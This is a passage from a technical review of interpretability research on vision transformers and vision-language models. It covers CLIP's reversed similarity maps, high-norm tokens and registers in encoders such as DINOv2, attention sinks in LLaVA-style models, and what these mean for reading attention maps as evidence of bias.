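Zhao and colleagues address the second problem by bringing in the gradient. Their map for CLIP gives patch j the value

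Hⱼ = max(0, Σ꜀ w꜀ λⱼ vⱼ꜀)

where vⱼ꜀ is entry c of the patch's value vector, and w꜀ is the gradient of the image-text score with respect to entry c of the attention output. If λⱼ were the attention weight, the sum would estimate how much the patch's contribution raises the score. But CLIP's attention is so sparse that the resulting maps show very little, so Zhao and colleagues instead scale the query-key scores to run from 0 to 1. For three patches with scores of 0, 5 and 10, softmax gives weights of 0.005%, 0.7% and 99.3%, while their scaling gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle patch becomes clearly visible although the model barely used it at that step. The gain in readability thus comes at the cost of no longer showing the proportions in which the model combined the values.

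### Maps of CLIP that mark the background

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text by comparing two vectors, the image's summary vector g and the text's vector t. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. An obvious way to draw a map is to replace the summary vector with each patch's own final vector pⱼ:

match = cos(g, t)

mapⱼ = cos(pⱼ, t)

Li and colleagues found in 2022 that such maps tend to be reversed, with the background bright and the object dark when the text names the object. To measure this, they scaled each map from 0 to 100 and subtracted the background's mean score from the object's. Averaged over three datasets, the difference was between −19 and −24 for all five versions of CLIP, which included both transformers and convolutional networks. Grad-CAM maps of the two transformer versions they compared were also reversed, but less strongly,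 at −12 and −10.

A reader could easily mistake this for a learned reliance on background. Photographs of boats usually contain water, so a map for "boat" that is bright on the water looks like a shortcut. The mistake is easier to make because the pattern recurs across pictures, and because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found a classifier that did rely on background, responding to plain blue bands around aeroplanes.

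The map does not show what CLIP used. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the final layer's patch vectors do not enter the matching score. Training therefore never compared them with the text, and changing them at that layer would not change the score. CLIP may still use water to recognise boats, but testing this would require a different method, such as covering the water and measuring the score again. The reversal across so many categories and versions is another reason to suspect a general property of CLIP rather than a separate shortcut for each object.

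### Explanations for the reversal

Li and colleagues (2022) blamed pooling, the step that combines the patches into one vector for the whole image. They first replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, a model trained on images alone whose attention follows objects better. The maps still marked the background, so poor attention did not seem to be the cause.

They then froze CLIP and trained new output projections with three kinds of pooling. The score contrast was −13.9 with CLIP's own attention pooling, −4.1 with plain averaging and +16.7 with max pooling, which takes the maximum over patches. Their explanation is that averaging moves features between object and background. For each of the 512 channels (entries of the image vector), they located the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. Compared with max pooling, attention pooling moved this location across the object's outline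 in 194 channels on average.

The experiment is good evidence that pooling can affect the direction of the map. The channel counts are weaker evidence, because the patch closest to an average may match it by coincidence. Max pooling also required newly trained projections, so its map describes a modified model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, moved the diagnosis to self-attention and the feed-forward networks. In the last layer, patches on an object often attended to patches with unrelated content. Li and colleagues attribute this to the separate matrices for queries, keys and values, which no training signal forced to link matching regions. Their corrected method, CLIP Surgery, replaces the usual attention with

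softmax(s · VVᵀ)V

where the rows of V are the patches' value vectors and s is a scaling factor. Patches now exchange information with patches whose values are similar.

The method keeps CLIP's normal computation and adds a parallel path from the seventh block onwards. This path sums the outputs of the modified attention and skips the feed-forward networks, whose outputs were often further from the matching text than those of the attention layers. To draw the map, the method compares the resulting patch vectors with the text. It then subtracts features common to all categories, because the maps for named objects shared many bright spots with a map for an empty text. Comparing a map with one for an empty text is also a useful check, since a spot that appears when the text is empty cannot be a response to a word.

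On the PASCAL Context dataset, the original map of one CLIP version had a score contrast of −16.7. Changing only the last layer's attention raised it to +29.1, accounting for most of the full method's improvement to +34.3. Changing several layers without the second path gave −7.7, because the altered outputs disrupted the layers after them.

Later work broadly confirms the reversal. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports higher text similarity for background and large plain areas than for patches with objects, and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports low similarity between words for an object and the patches containing it. Lee and Choi ranked CLIP's 576 patches by their similarity to phrases describing one object in a photograph, and found the object's own patches concentrated near the bottom. *TeD-Loc* (2025) claims only that text and patch vectors are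 not necessarily correlated. *AnchorPrune* (2026) got better results with the negated similarity than with the raw similarity when choosing which image tokens to keep in LLaVA-1.5, but explicitly does not claim that the reversal is universal.

Researchers agree less on the cause. Lee and Choi attribute the reversal to CLIP's training, which aligns only the summary vectors of the image and the text. They add that the text's summary token puts 68% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and only 14% on the words describing the object. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) instead emphasises a few "global patches" that draw attention from every other patch and weaken the links between neighbouring regions.

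In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the main problem is not attention but the residual connection, which carries each token's existing vector past the attention step. They labelled every patch with its best-matching category, using the last layer's full output, the attention output alone and the carried vectors alone. They then scored the overlap between the labelled regions and hand-drawn ones from 0 to 100. The full output scored 4.4, the attention output 11.6 and the carried vectors 0.01. A few very large entries dominate the carried vectors, so the vectors for different patches point in similar directions and cosine similarity hardly separates them.

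Two more results support their view. In the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, some of the usual changes to attention made the labels worse unless Lan and colleagues also removed the residual connection. Removing only the last feed-forward network did not help.

The two accounts are partly compatible because they concern different errors. Li and colleagues measured whether an object scores higher than the background for one word, while Lan and colleagues measured which word scores highest at each patch. Brightening a patch by the same amount for every word changes the first result but not the second. Lan and colleagues also suggest that the changes to attention worked partly by making attention's output larger relative to the carried vectors.

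A corrected map may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not show what the model relied on. Score contrast is higher when a map marks the named object, so a map that correctly showed CLIP recognising boats by the water would score badly. Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting and inserting the pixels that each map ranked highest. CLIP Surgery did about as well as their own method on insertion but poorly on deletion, because it gives nearly the same high value to the whole object rather than singling out the most important pixels. Researchers still use CLIP Surgery to explain models. For example, *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study models that represent places on Earth, citing Grad-CAM's tendency to mark the background in CLIP.

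### The random-weights check

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, introduced a simple test of whether a map depends on what a model has learned, which is to draw the map, replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, and draw it again. The researchers randomised image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps using rank correlation and structural similarity. In a second test, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels.

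Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights changed. Randomising the higher layers hardly changed the guided backpropagation maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a tool that needs no training. Since a tag has sharp edges, this may help explain why, in the later experiment with planted hospital tags, guided backpropagation strongly marked the tag on dog pictures even in models that did not use it.

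If a peak in the attention map remains when the model's weights are replaced with random ones, it is not evidence of a learned bias. It may come from edges in the picture, padding or the method of drawing the map.

A map that passes the check depends on the learned weights, but it may not mark what the output depends on. Grad-CAM passes even though its averaging can colour places the network did not use. CLIP's similarity maps would probably pass too, since random weights would scramble both the patch and text vectors. An attention sink that developed during training would probably also disappear with random weights, even if it had nothing to do with watermarks or stereotypes.

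When the check is applied to an attention map from layer 12, randomising from the output end leaves the map unchanged until the procedure reaches that layer, because its attention weights depend only on the layers up to that point. Someone who stopped earlier would wrongly conclude that the map does not depend on the model. The comparison should use the attention shares themselves, over several sets of random weights, rather than the map's colours. Random weights may produce nearly even attention, and min-max scaling will still make one patch bright.

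## High-norm patches in the vision encoder

The second premise of the argument from peak to bias is that attention responds to what a patch shows. If a copyright notice attracts the attention, the bright spot should move with the notice and disappear if the notice is removed. Many vision encoders have bright spots that behave differently. They tend to fall on plain sky, wall or grass, and the vectors for those patches contain little information about that part of the picture.

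In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to a small group of patch vectors with unusually large norms. They were studying DINOv2, which, like its predecessor DINO, learned from images alone. DINO's attention maps followed objects closely enough for a method called LOST to find objects without labels. LOST worked poorly with DINOv2, whose maps had isolated peaks in the background. They found similar peaks in DeiT-III, an encoder trained on class labels, and in OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP.

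### Where high-norm tokens appear

In ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors from the last layer have a norm, or length, between 0 and 100, but a separate group has much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff at 150, which 2.37% of the patch vectors exceeded. On a 16 by 16 grid, that is about six patches per picture. These high-norm vectors separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes.

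To find out which patches become high-norm tokens, the researchers compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours. The researchers interpret this to mean that a large, well-trained encoder learns to recognise patches whose content also appears in neighbouring patches, discards that content, and uses the freed space to store information about the whole image.

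The location of high-norm patches therefore depends on the picture, but this offers little help in finding watermarks. Lettering usually differs from its surroundings, so a high-norm token is more likely to fall on the grass beside a copyright notice than on the notice itself. On a map enlarged to the size of the photograph, the two locations can be hard to tell apart.

High-norm tokens are also more common near the edges of the picture, where watermarks tend to be. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues suggest this is because people usually put their subject in the middle of a photograph, which leaves plain background at the border. The official DINOv2 model also had vertical stripes of positions with many high-norm tokens. The researchers traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank a 16 by 16 grid of position data to 7 by 7 without smoothing.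 The stripes disappeared in models trained with smoothing, so a resizing step can cause a peak to recur in the same column of many pictures.

### What their vectors contain

A probe is a simple model trained to predict one kind of information from another model's vectors. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from DINOv2. Two tested for local information, one by predicting the patch's position in the grid and the other by reconstructing its pixels. The others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

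| What the probe had to recover | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A vector that began as a patch of empty sky could be used to identify the aircraft in 79.1% of pictures, not far below the 87.3% for the encoder's summary token. The same vector predicted the pixels of its own patch poorly. An attention peak on such a token shows that other tokens attend to a summary of the image, which happens to be stored at a position that the attention map shows as sky.

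High-norm tokens have only a small advantage on ImageNet, where a normal token was enough to identify the right category out of 1,000 in almost two thirds of pictures. Normal tokens therefore also contain a good deal of information about the rest of the image. The advantage of high-norm tokens is clearest on fine distinctions, such as between types of aircraft.

Probes show which information a simple model can extract, but the encoder may not use all of it. The position result is also hard to interpret exactly, because high-norm tokens cluster near the border and a probe can gain some accuracy by guessing common positions. The main contrast has nevertheless held up. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on the largest DINOv2 and found an even wider gap in position accuracy, 45.48% for normal tokens and 7.60% for high-norm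 ones. Accuracy on ImageNet categories was 50.04% for normal tokens and 68.33% for high-norm ones.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of separate features, they concluded that these tokens carry texture and background structure. They also found that removing the five most active features from the tokens changed the encoder's output by only 0.31%.

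This is weak evidence against the summary account. The analysis covers layer 8 of the smallest released DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no separate high-norm group. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a rule that selects some tokens in any model. They also labelled the features by having a vision-language model describe the image patches where each feature was strongest, so background patches will get descriptions of background whatever their vectors contain.

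### Moving the peak without changing the picture

The most direct test of the second premise is to move the peak without changing the picture. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They tracked the largest patch norm through OpenCLIP on 1,000 pictures and found that it jumped in the feed-forward network of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons were consistently very active on the high-norm patches, and those neurons were active on every such patch.

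The researchers then searched the layers before the jump for neurons that were very active on these patches, and intervened in the ten most active. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This also changed the activity in layer 6. The chosen patch became the high-norm token, and the summary token's attention moved to it. The researchers could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Copying equally high activations into randomly selected neurons had little effect, so the result depends on these particular neurons. DINOv2 responded in the same way.

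Every pixel remained the same, so the peak should have stayed where it was if the patch's content had attracted the attention. The encoder still needs high-norm tokens somewhere, but their location can change. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

A further experiment tested what happens to the image content underneath high-norm tokens. CLIP often misclassifies an object as whatever is written on it. On about 1,000 photographs with a misleading word over an object, the word caused CLIP to misclassify the object 50.5% of the time. Moving high-norm tokens onto the lettering reduced this to 7.5%. Painting over the lettering with its average colour gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

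Turning a patch into a high-norm token therefore removed the influence of its content about as well as covering the patch did. If an encoder turned a patch containing a copyright notice into a high-norm token, the notice would become the brightest spot on the map but lose most of its effect on the output. But the intervention took place early in the encoder. If a token becomes high-norm in a late layer, its content may already have spread to other tokens.

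### Peaks that stay in one corner

In some encoders, the location of the peak hardly depends on the image. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* describes four patches in the top left corner of DINOv2 that attract attention in every image. The cause appears to be the position embedding, a learned vector that the encoder adds to each patch to mark its place in the grid. The embeddings of these four patches point in almost the same direction and are longer than average.

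An experiment that exchanged the embeddings of corner and centre patches supports this. Before the exchange, the corner patches had a column sum of 80.3 and the centre patches had 1.0, where the average is 1. Afterwards, the corner patches had 1.7 and the centre patches had 79.8. Setting all position embeddings to zero removed the peaks completely.

SigLIP has four such patches in the bottom left corner, established by layer 4. The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had their source tag in the same corner, so a map of SigLIP's attention on them would probably show a peak there whether or not a photograph had the tag. In CLIP's middle layers, attention concentrates on a few patches whose positions vary from image to image. In the last layer, the summary token attends to these patches 56.5 times as much as to regular patches. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* attributes SigLIP's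 fixed corner to its lack of a summary token, which in CLIP can take up surplus attention. The two encoders were also trained differently, so comparing them does not isolate this cause.

Further training does not necessarily move the peaks. Depth Anything V2 started from DINOv2, and its developers updated every parameter to teach it to estimate depth. Its peaks are still in the same four corner patches, although the concentration fell from 292 to 200 times the median. A peak in a fine-tuned model may therefore come from the original encoder, even if none of the fine-tuning images contain anything unusual in that corner.

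A high norm does not seem to cause the extra attention. In DINOv2, the corner patches receive more attention from the first layer onwards, but their norms jump only at layer 8, where one feed-forward network multiplies them by about 52. A token's key determines how much attention it receives, and the encoder rescales every vector to a standard size before computing the key, so the vector's direction matters much more than its length. Swapping the directions of the keys between corner patches and normal ones transferred 99% of the attention, while swapping only their lengths transferred less than 2%. Multiplying the norms of normal patches by 50 did not draw attention to them.

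High norm and high attention can also occur separately. Baxevanakis and colleagues found images in which DINOv2-Large had a dominant attention peak on a patch with an ordinary norm. Measuring norms alone can therefore miss these peaks.

In the same study, small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP also had high-norm tokens, so the effect is not limited to very large encoders. OpenCLIP's Base model was at least as affected as its much larger Huge model. Encoders with a different design did not fit the summary account. In Swin, which limits attention to small windows, high-norm tokens reproduced their own pixels slightly better than normal ones did. Finding high-norm tokens in an encoder is therefore not enough to establish what they contain.

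The studies do not fully agree. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* appears to use the Base size of DINOv2, in which the other two studies found no high-norm tokens. Those two studies measured the output of the last layer, while *Anatomy* followed all layers, which may explain part of the difference. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not know why these tokens arise.

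### Registers

If an encoder uses background patches as storage, giving it separate storage should free those patches. Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, to the input. A register starts as a learned vector, corresponds to no part of the image, and takes part in attention like any other token. The model discards it after the last layer. The researchers trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III from scratch with and without registers. The high-norm patches disappeared in all three models when they had registers. One register was enough to remove the visible peaks, and the main experiments used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

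The registers took over the role of the high-norm patches. A probe on a high-norm patch recognised 73.3% of aircraft in a DINOv2 model without registers, while a probe on the register recognised 71.1% in the model with one register.

Jiang and colleagues achieved something similar without retraining. They added an empty token to a finished model and moved the activity of the responsible neurons there, making it a test-time register. Both groups then ran LOST, which locates objects by comparing patches with one another. The scores give the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures in which it found an object correctly:

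| Encoder and study | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, Darcet and colleagues | 11.7 | 27.1 | – |
| DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues | 35.3 | 55.4 | – |
| OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues | 38.8 | 37.1 | – |
| DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues | 30.8 | – | 30.9 |

Registers helped DINOv2 a great deal but did not help OpenCLIP, although they removed its attention peaks too. This is probably because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on DINOv2's keys but on OpenCLIP's values. OpenCLIP's high-norm patches stood out clearly in the keys and queries, which determine attention, but not in the values, which determine what attention passes on. An encoder trained with text, as most vision-language models' encoders are, can therefore have a striking attention peak whose abnormality barely affects the result.

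A cleaner map also does not always outline the object better. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the bright region of the summary token's map overlapped with the main object. DINOv2 scored 38.3 without registers, 33.9 with trained registers and 38.9 with a test-time register. But the trained registers raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 87.6% to 91.4%, so the ranking depends on the measure.

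The researchers also put a test-time register into the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, while several bright background spots disappeared from the language model's attention maps over the image. Anyone who had read those spots as evidence of bias would have been interpreting a pattern whose removal did not noticeably worsen the model's answers. One of the cleaned maps also revealed a real error. When asked about the man closest to the camera, the model had attended to the wrong person.

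### Clean maps that leave out the registers

Once the stray peaks are gone, the map looks trustworthy, and a reader will naturally take the remaining bright patches as the ones that determine the output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this in DINOv2 and found that in large models it is often wrong. They call the underlying belief the patch integration assumption. It holds that the summary token's output is a weighted average of the patches, with the attention map showing the weights. With registers, the output of the attention step has two parts:

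o = Σ_patches aᵢvᵢ + Σ_registers aⱼvⱼ

The map shows only the weights aᵢ in the first sum. If it also uses min-max scaling, it looks the same whether the patches receive 95% of the attention or 5%.

In the last layer of the Small and Base models, the summary token attended mostly to patches. In the Large and Giant models it attended more to the registers, though this varied greatly between images in the Giant model. Attention alone does not show how much each part contributes to the output, so Lappe and Giese also computed the output with only the patches or only the registers and compared each version with the full output.

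They used a measure called linear centred kernel alignment. Let each row of X be the full output for one image and each row of Y the partial output for the same image, after subtracting the averages:

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

The matrix XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images in the full output, and YYᵀ contains the same for the partial output. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 1 when both outputs arrange the images in the same way and close to 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

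For the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. The match became much worse as model size increased, and in the Giant model the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did. A second test confirmed this, as classifiers trained on the full output performed poorly in the two larger models when given only the patch contribution.

A clean map can be misleading. In one image, the Giant model with registers produced a visibly tidier map than the version without them, yet the cosine similarity between the patch contribution and the total output of the attention step was −0.0092. The two vectors were practically at right angles, so the bright patches on the map had almost no effect on the direction of the output. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this extreme in every image.

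The problem remains without registers. The summary token also keeps its previous vector through the residual connection and can accumulate information over many layers. In the Giant model without registers, this carried-over vector was much larger than the patch contribution, and the summary token was already close to its final state one layer earlier. The last attention step made only small corrections, and the last layer's map shows where they came from.

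Earlier layers collected the information in the registers and the carried-over vector from image patches, but a map of the last layer cannot show which ones. A watermark could therefore influence the output through a register even if the map shows little attention on the watermark's own patch. The clean map removes a source of false alarms about bias, but it can also hide real bias.

The finding is limited to DINOv2, whose Small and Base models satisfied the assumption. It also concerns the summary token, but LLaVA-1.5 passes only its 576 patch vectors to the language model. A map of the summary token's attention therefore describes such a model's answer even less directly.

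### What other tokens receive from a peak

The probes showed that a high-norm token contains a summary of the image. Whether the tokens that attend to it receive that summary is a separate question. Suppose that in one head, nearly all tokens put most of their attention on the same token s. The output for each token i is then approximately

oᵢ ≈ αᵢₛvₛ

If the value vₛ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, and if vₛ is large, every token receives roughly the same vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases in the Giant DINOv2. In the early and middle layers, the values were often less than a fifth of the normal size. In deeper layers, the values were normal in size, and the heads sent almost the same vector to all tokens. The attention maps of the two cases look alike.

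Fesser and colleagues tested what these peaks do by changing their values and measuring the effect on the final patch vectors. Setting the small values to zero changed little, but setting the larger ones to zero changed a lot, so the peaks with larger values do affect the output. However, replacing a large value with one from a peak in a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value. This means that in the heads they tested, the peaks mostly supplied something that is the same for every image.

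This need not contradict the probe results, because a vector can contain both a constant part and a part specific to the image. Lappe and Giese found that the strongest register in the Giant model had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, because a few very large entries dominated the vector. For example, if two images produce the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.999, but it falls to 0 without the shared first entry. The rescaling before attention shrinks the very large entries, and each head can then use the constant part, the specific part or both.

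The distinction may also help explain another apparent conflict. Switching off the responsible neurons harmed OpenCLIP, whereas *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that setting two, four or eight of CLIP's peak patches to zero left its accuracy at about 54%. The first intervention removed high-norm tokens across the whole image, while the second removed selected patches in a different model. Those patches may have contributed nothing, or other patches may have taken their place.

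### Background patches that resemble the whole image

Registers remove high norms without making background patches purely local. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each patch vector with the summary token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box around the object. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the most similar patch was inside the box in 42.7% of pictures without registers and 41.5% with them. The figures were 39.8% and 37.6% for OpenCLIP, and 68.4% for a convolutional network. These results come from similarity maps, not attention weights, and such maps tend to be reversed in CLIP.

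Shi and colleagues then hid parts of the picture from a trained classifier. Hiding the half of the patches most similar to the summary token did not reduce the classifier's accuracy and sometimes slightly improved it, while hiding the least similar patches reduced accuracy sharply. They attribute this to attention spreading information about the object into the many background patches, which then resemble the summary token. In support of this, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of pictures with the top patch on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%. It also lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the restriction changed more than the location of the peak.

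They call the background patches "shortcuts", meaning convenient places for the model to represent the image. A shortcut learned from a dataset artefact would depend on the background's own content, but the classifier performed just as well when that content was hidden. Removing the background tokens after the encoder has stored information about the object in them would be a different test and could well give a different result.

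## Attention sinks in the language model

The second premise, that attention responds to what a patch shows, can also fail in the language model backbone. Even before a language model is connected to a vision encoder, some of its tokens attract attention almost regardless of their content. Once it is connected, some image tokens behave the same way.

### Text sinks

In a language model, a large share of the attention often goes to a text sink, a token with little meaning such as the marker at the start of the sequence, a full stop or a line break. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a text sink's key works like a constant bias, attracting every query, while its value is close to zero. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head can use the sink to add very little. If a head puts 90% of its attention on a token whose value is zero, its output is a tenth of what it would be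 if all its attention went to the other tokens in the same proportions.

Vision-language models inherit the text sink from their backbone. Zhang and colleagues measured it in ten models on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, and found that the backbone alone determines which token becomes the sink. In models built on Qwen3 or Mistral, the sink is the first token. In the one built on Qwen2.5, it is a line break in the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the user's input), and in Gemma-4 it is a marker near the start that opens a turn. In the seven models without Gemma-4's restricted attention, the text sink received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question, averaged over the layers they examined.

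Text sinks also have vectors in which a few entries, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier work on language models found these entries at the same positions in the vector for every input, and fine-tuning does not move them. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, they are at positions 1415 and 2533.

### Image tokens with the same large entries

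The irrelevant peaks stayed the same for every word, so the cause seemed to lie in the image tokens themselves. Because LLaVA-1.5-7B has a backbone derived from LLaMA-2, Kang and colleagues checked whether its image tokens had the same large entries. The vectors at the irrelevant peaks had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, but those at peaks on relevant objects did not.

Kang and colleagues call these positions sink dimensions and score a vector x by how much they stand out:

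φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √((1/D) Σₘ xₘ²)

The denominator is the typical size of an entry, and D is the number of entries. If all entries had the same size, φ would be 1, and if a sink dimension held the only nonzero entry, φ would be √4096 = 64. Kang and colleagues classify a token as a sink when φ is at least 20, which means that a single entry accounts for at least about a tenth of the vector's squared length (20²/4096). In a sample of 100 questions, the image tokens with high attention separated clearly into a group with low φ and a group with high φ.

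The sink dimensions differ between backbones. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, they are 458 and 2570. In every model examined, the image sinks used the same dimensions as the start marker. LLaMA-2 had its sink dimensions before LLaVA was trained on pictures, so a regularity in the pictures cannot have created them. Such a regularity could still affect which image tokens activate those dimensions, a question Kang and colleagues leave open.

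Sinks lie on the background slightly more often than image tokens overall. In PASCAL VOC, 90.5% of sinks were on the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In COCO, another collection of photographs, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. Because most of a typical picture is background, an attention peak there is only weak evidence that the token is a sink.

Kang and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B needs these tokens by blocking its text tokens from attending to image sinks. Performance hardly changed on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead.

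The control was imperfect because it chose new random tokens in every layer, whereas a sink usually stays a sink from layer 2 onwards. Kang and colleagues also point out that setting attention weights to zero puts the model in a state it did not encounter in training. Image tokens could also still attend to the sinks, so information from a sink's patch might have reached the answer through other image tokens. The test shows that text tokens do not need to attend directly to the sinks, but it does not show that the image patches at those positions are irrelevant.

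Measurements of each token's contribution, made without changing the model, support this. On average, the contributions of sinks had a much smaller norm than those of image tokens, despite the sinks' large attention weights.

### Redistributing the attention

Kang and colleagues treated the attention on sinks as a spare budget and proposed giving it to the rest of the image. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, changes only some heads. For a given text token, a head qualifies if it gives at least 20% of its attention to the image and if enough of that attention goes to tokens that are not sinks. The required fraction is 50%, 80% or 90%, depending on the type of task. In these heads, the method removes 60% of the attention on each sink and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to what they already have:

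Ω = 0.6 · Σₛ αᵢₛ

α′ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ + Ω · αᵢⱼ / Σₘ αᵢₘ

The first sum runs over all sinks, including text sinks, and the second over the image tokens that are not sinks. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to a text sink, 20% to an image sink, 20% to other image tokens and 10% to other text. The method moves 42% of the total attention, and the share on one patch of the object rises from 5% to 15.5%.

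All six models Kang and colleagues tested improved on every benchmark, mostly by a few points or less. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, went from 84.8% to 85.9% accuracy on POPE. But when they applied the method to all heads instead of the selected ones, the model could no longer produce answers. At least some heads therefore depend on having a sink for their attention.

The gains are weak evidence that image sinks had been distracting the model. In the example above, 30 of the 42 percentage points come from the text sink, so the method mainly increases total attention to the image. Zhang and colleagues redistributed only the image sinks' attention in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times in the first and doubled or tripled in the second, but accuracy stayed flat in both.

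### High-norm tokens from the vision encoder

The vision encoder also produces unusual high-norm tokens on background patches. Researchers disagree about whether these tokens become sinks in the language model and whether they carry useful information.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced high-norm patch vectors from CLIP into the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most patch vectors had a norm below 60, but three to five in a typical picture exceeded 100. While generating its answer, the model gave these tokens about seven times as much attention as the rest. In the backbone, their large entries were at positions 982, 2494 and 3263 for every picture and question, rather than at the sink dimensions 1415 and 2533. These entries became large only after the model was trained on images and text together. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish encoder sinks from sinks that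 arise in the backbone.

Over 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, a backbone sink 1.27% and any other image token 0.15%. If these are shares of the attention given to the image, as their size suggests, an encoder sink gets about 6.5 times what it would get if that attention were spread evenly. Zhang and colleagues require 100 times the even share for a token to count as a sink, although they measure attention from the question rather than the answer and look at individual layers. The two studies may therefore describe tokens that receive very different amounts of attention.

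Luo and colleagues argue that encoder sinks summarise the picture. They blocked all attention to the image tokens inside the backbone, so each image token passed through the layers on its own, and recorded which words the output layer assigned to it. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the encoder sinks were strongly associated with the words "cat" and "person". Other image tokens produced far fewer related words.

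They then tested the model on 600 questions from existing benchmarks, giving it either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. The model did well with the sinks alone on what the study calls global tasks, while removing them improved its results on local ones. However, Luo and colleagues defined global tasks by the low complexity of the picture, as rated by GPT-4o. The result may therefore show that a few tokens can summarise a simple picture, rather than that they help with every question about a whole scene.

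Luo and colleagues moved the encoder sinks in four other models to the front of the image sequence, where all later image tokens can attend to them. All four models gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures. Three lost up to about a point on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. This loss would be expected if the sinks lack local detail.

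Luo and colleagues criticise Kang and colleagues for possibly conflating the two types of sink. But if encoder sinks do not use dimensions 1415 and 2533, Kang and colleagues' score should miss most of them. The redistribution would then give encoder sinks more attention, which could explain some of its benefit.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same model, that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders. They counted a token as an encoder sink if its norm in CLIP's last layer exceeded 75, and averaged each picture's sinks into one vector. Across 1,000 random pictures, these averages had cosine similarities above 0.99. The backbone made little use of the sinks, and removing them gave an average benchmark score of 52.8, compared with 52.7 for the full model.

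Some of this disagreement comes from the tests. A similarity of 0.99 doesn't rule out differences between pictures, because a few very large entries can make vectors look alike, as Lappe and Giese found for DINOv2's registers. Averaging each picture's sinks also hides differences among those sinks. The experiments that removed tokens also tested different things. Luo and colleagues showed that encoder sinks contain enough information to answer some questions, while Fan and colleagues showed that the model can do without them. Both findings would be true if other image tokens contained the same information.

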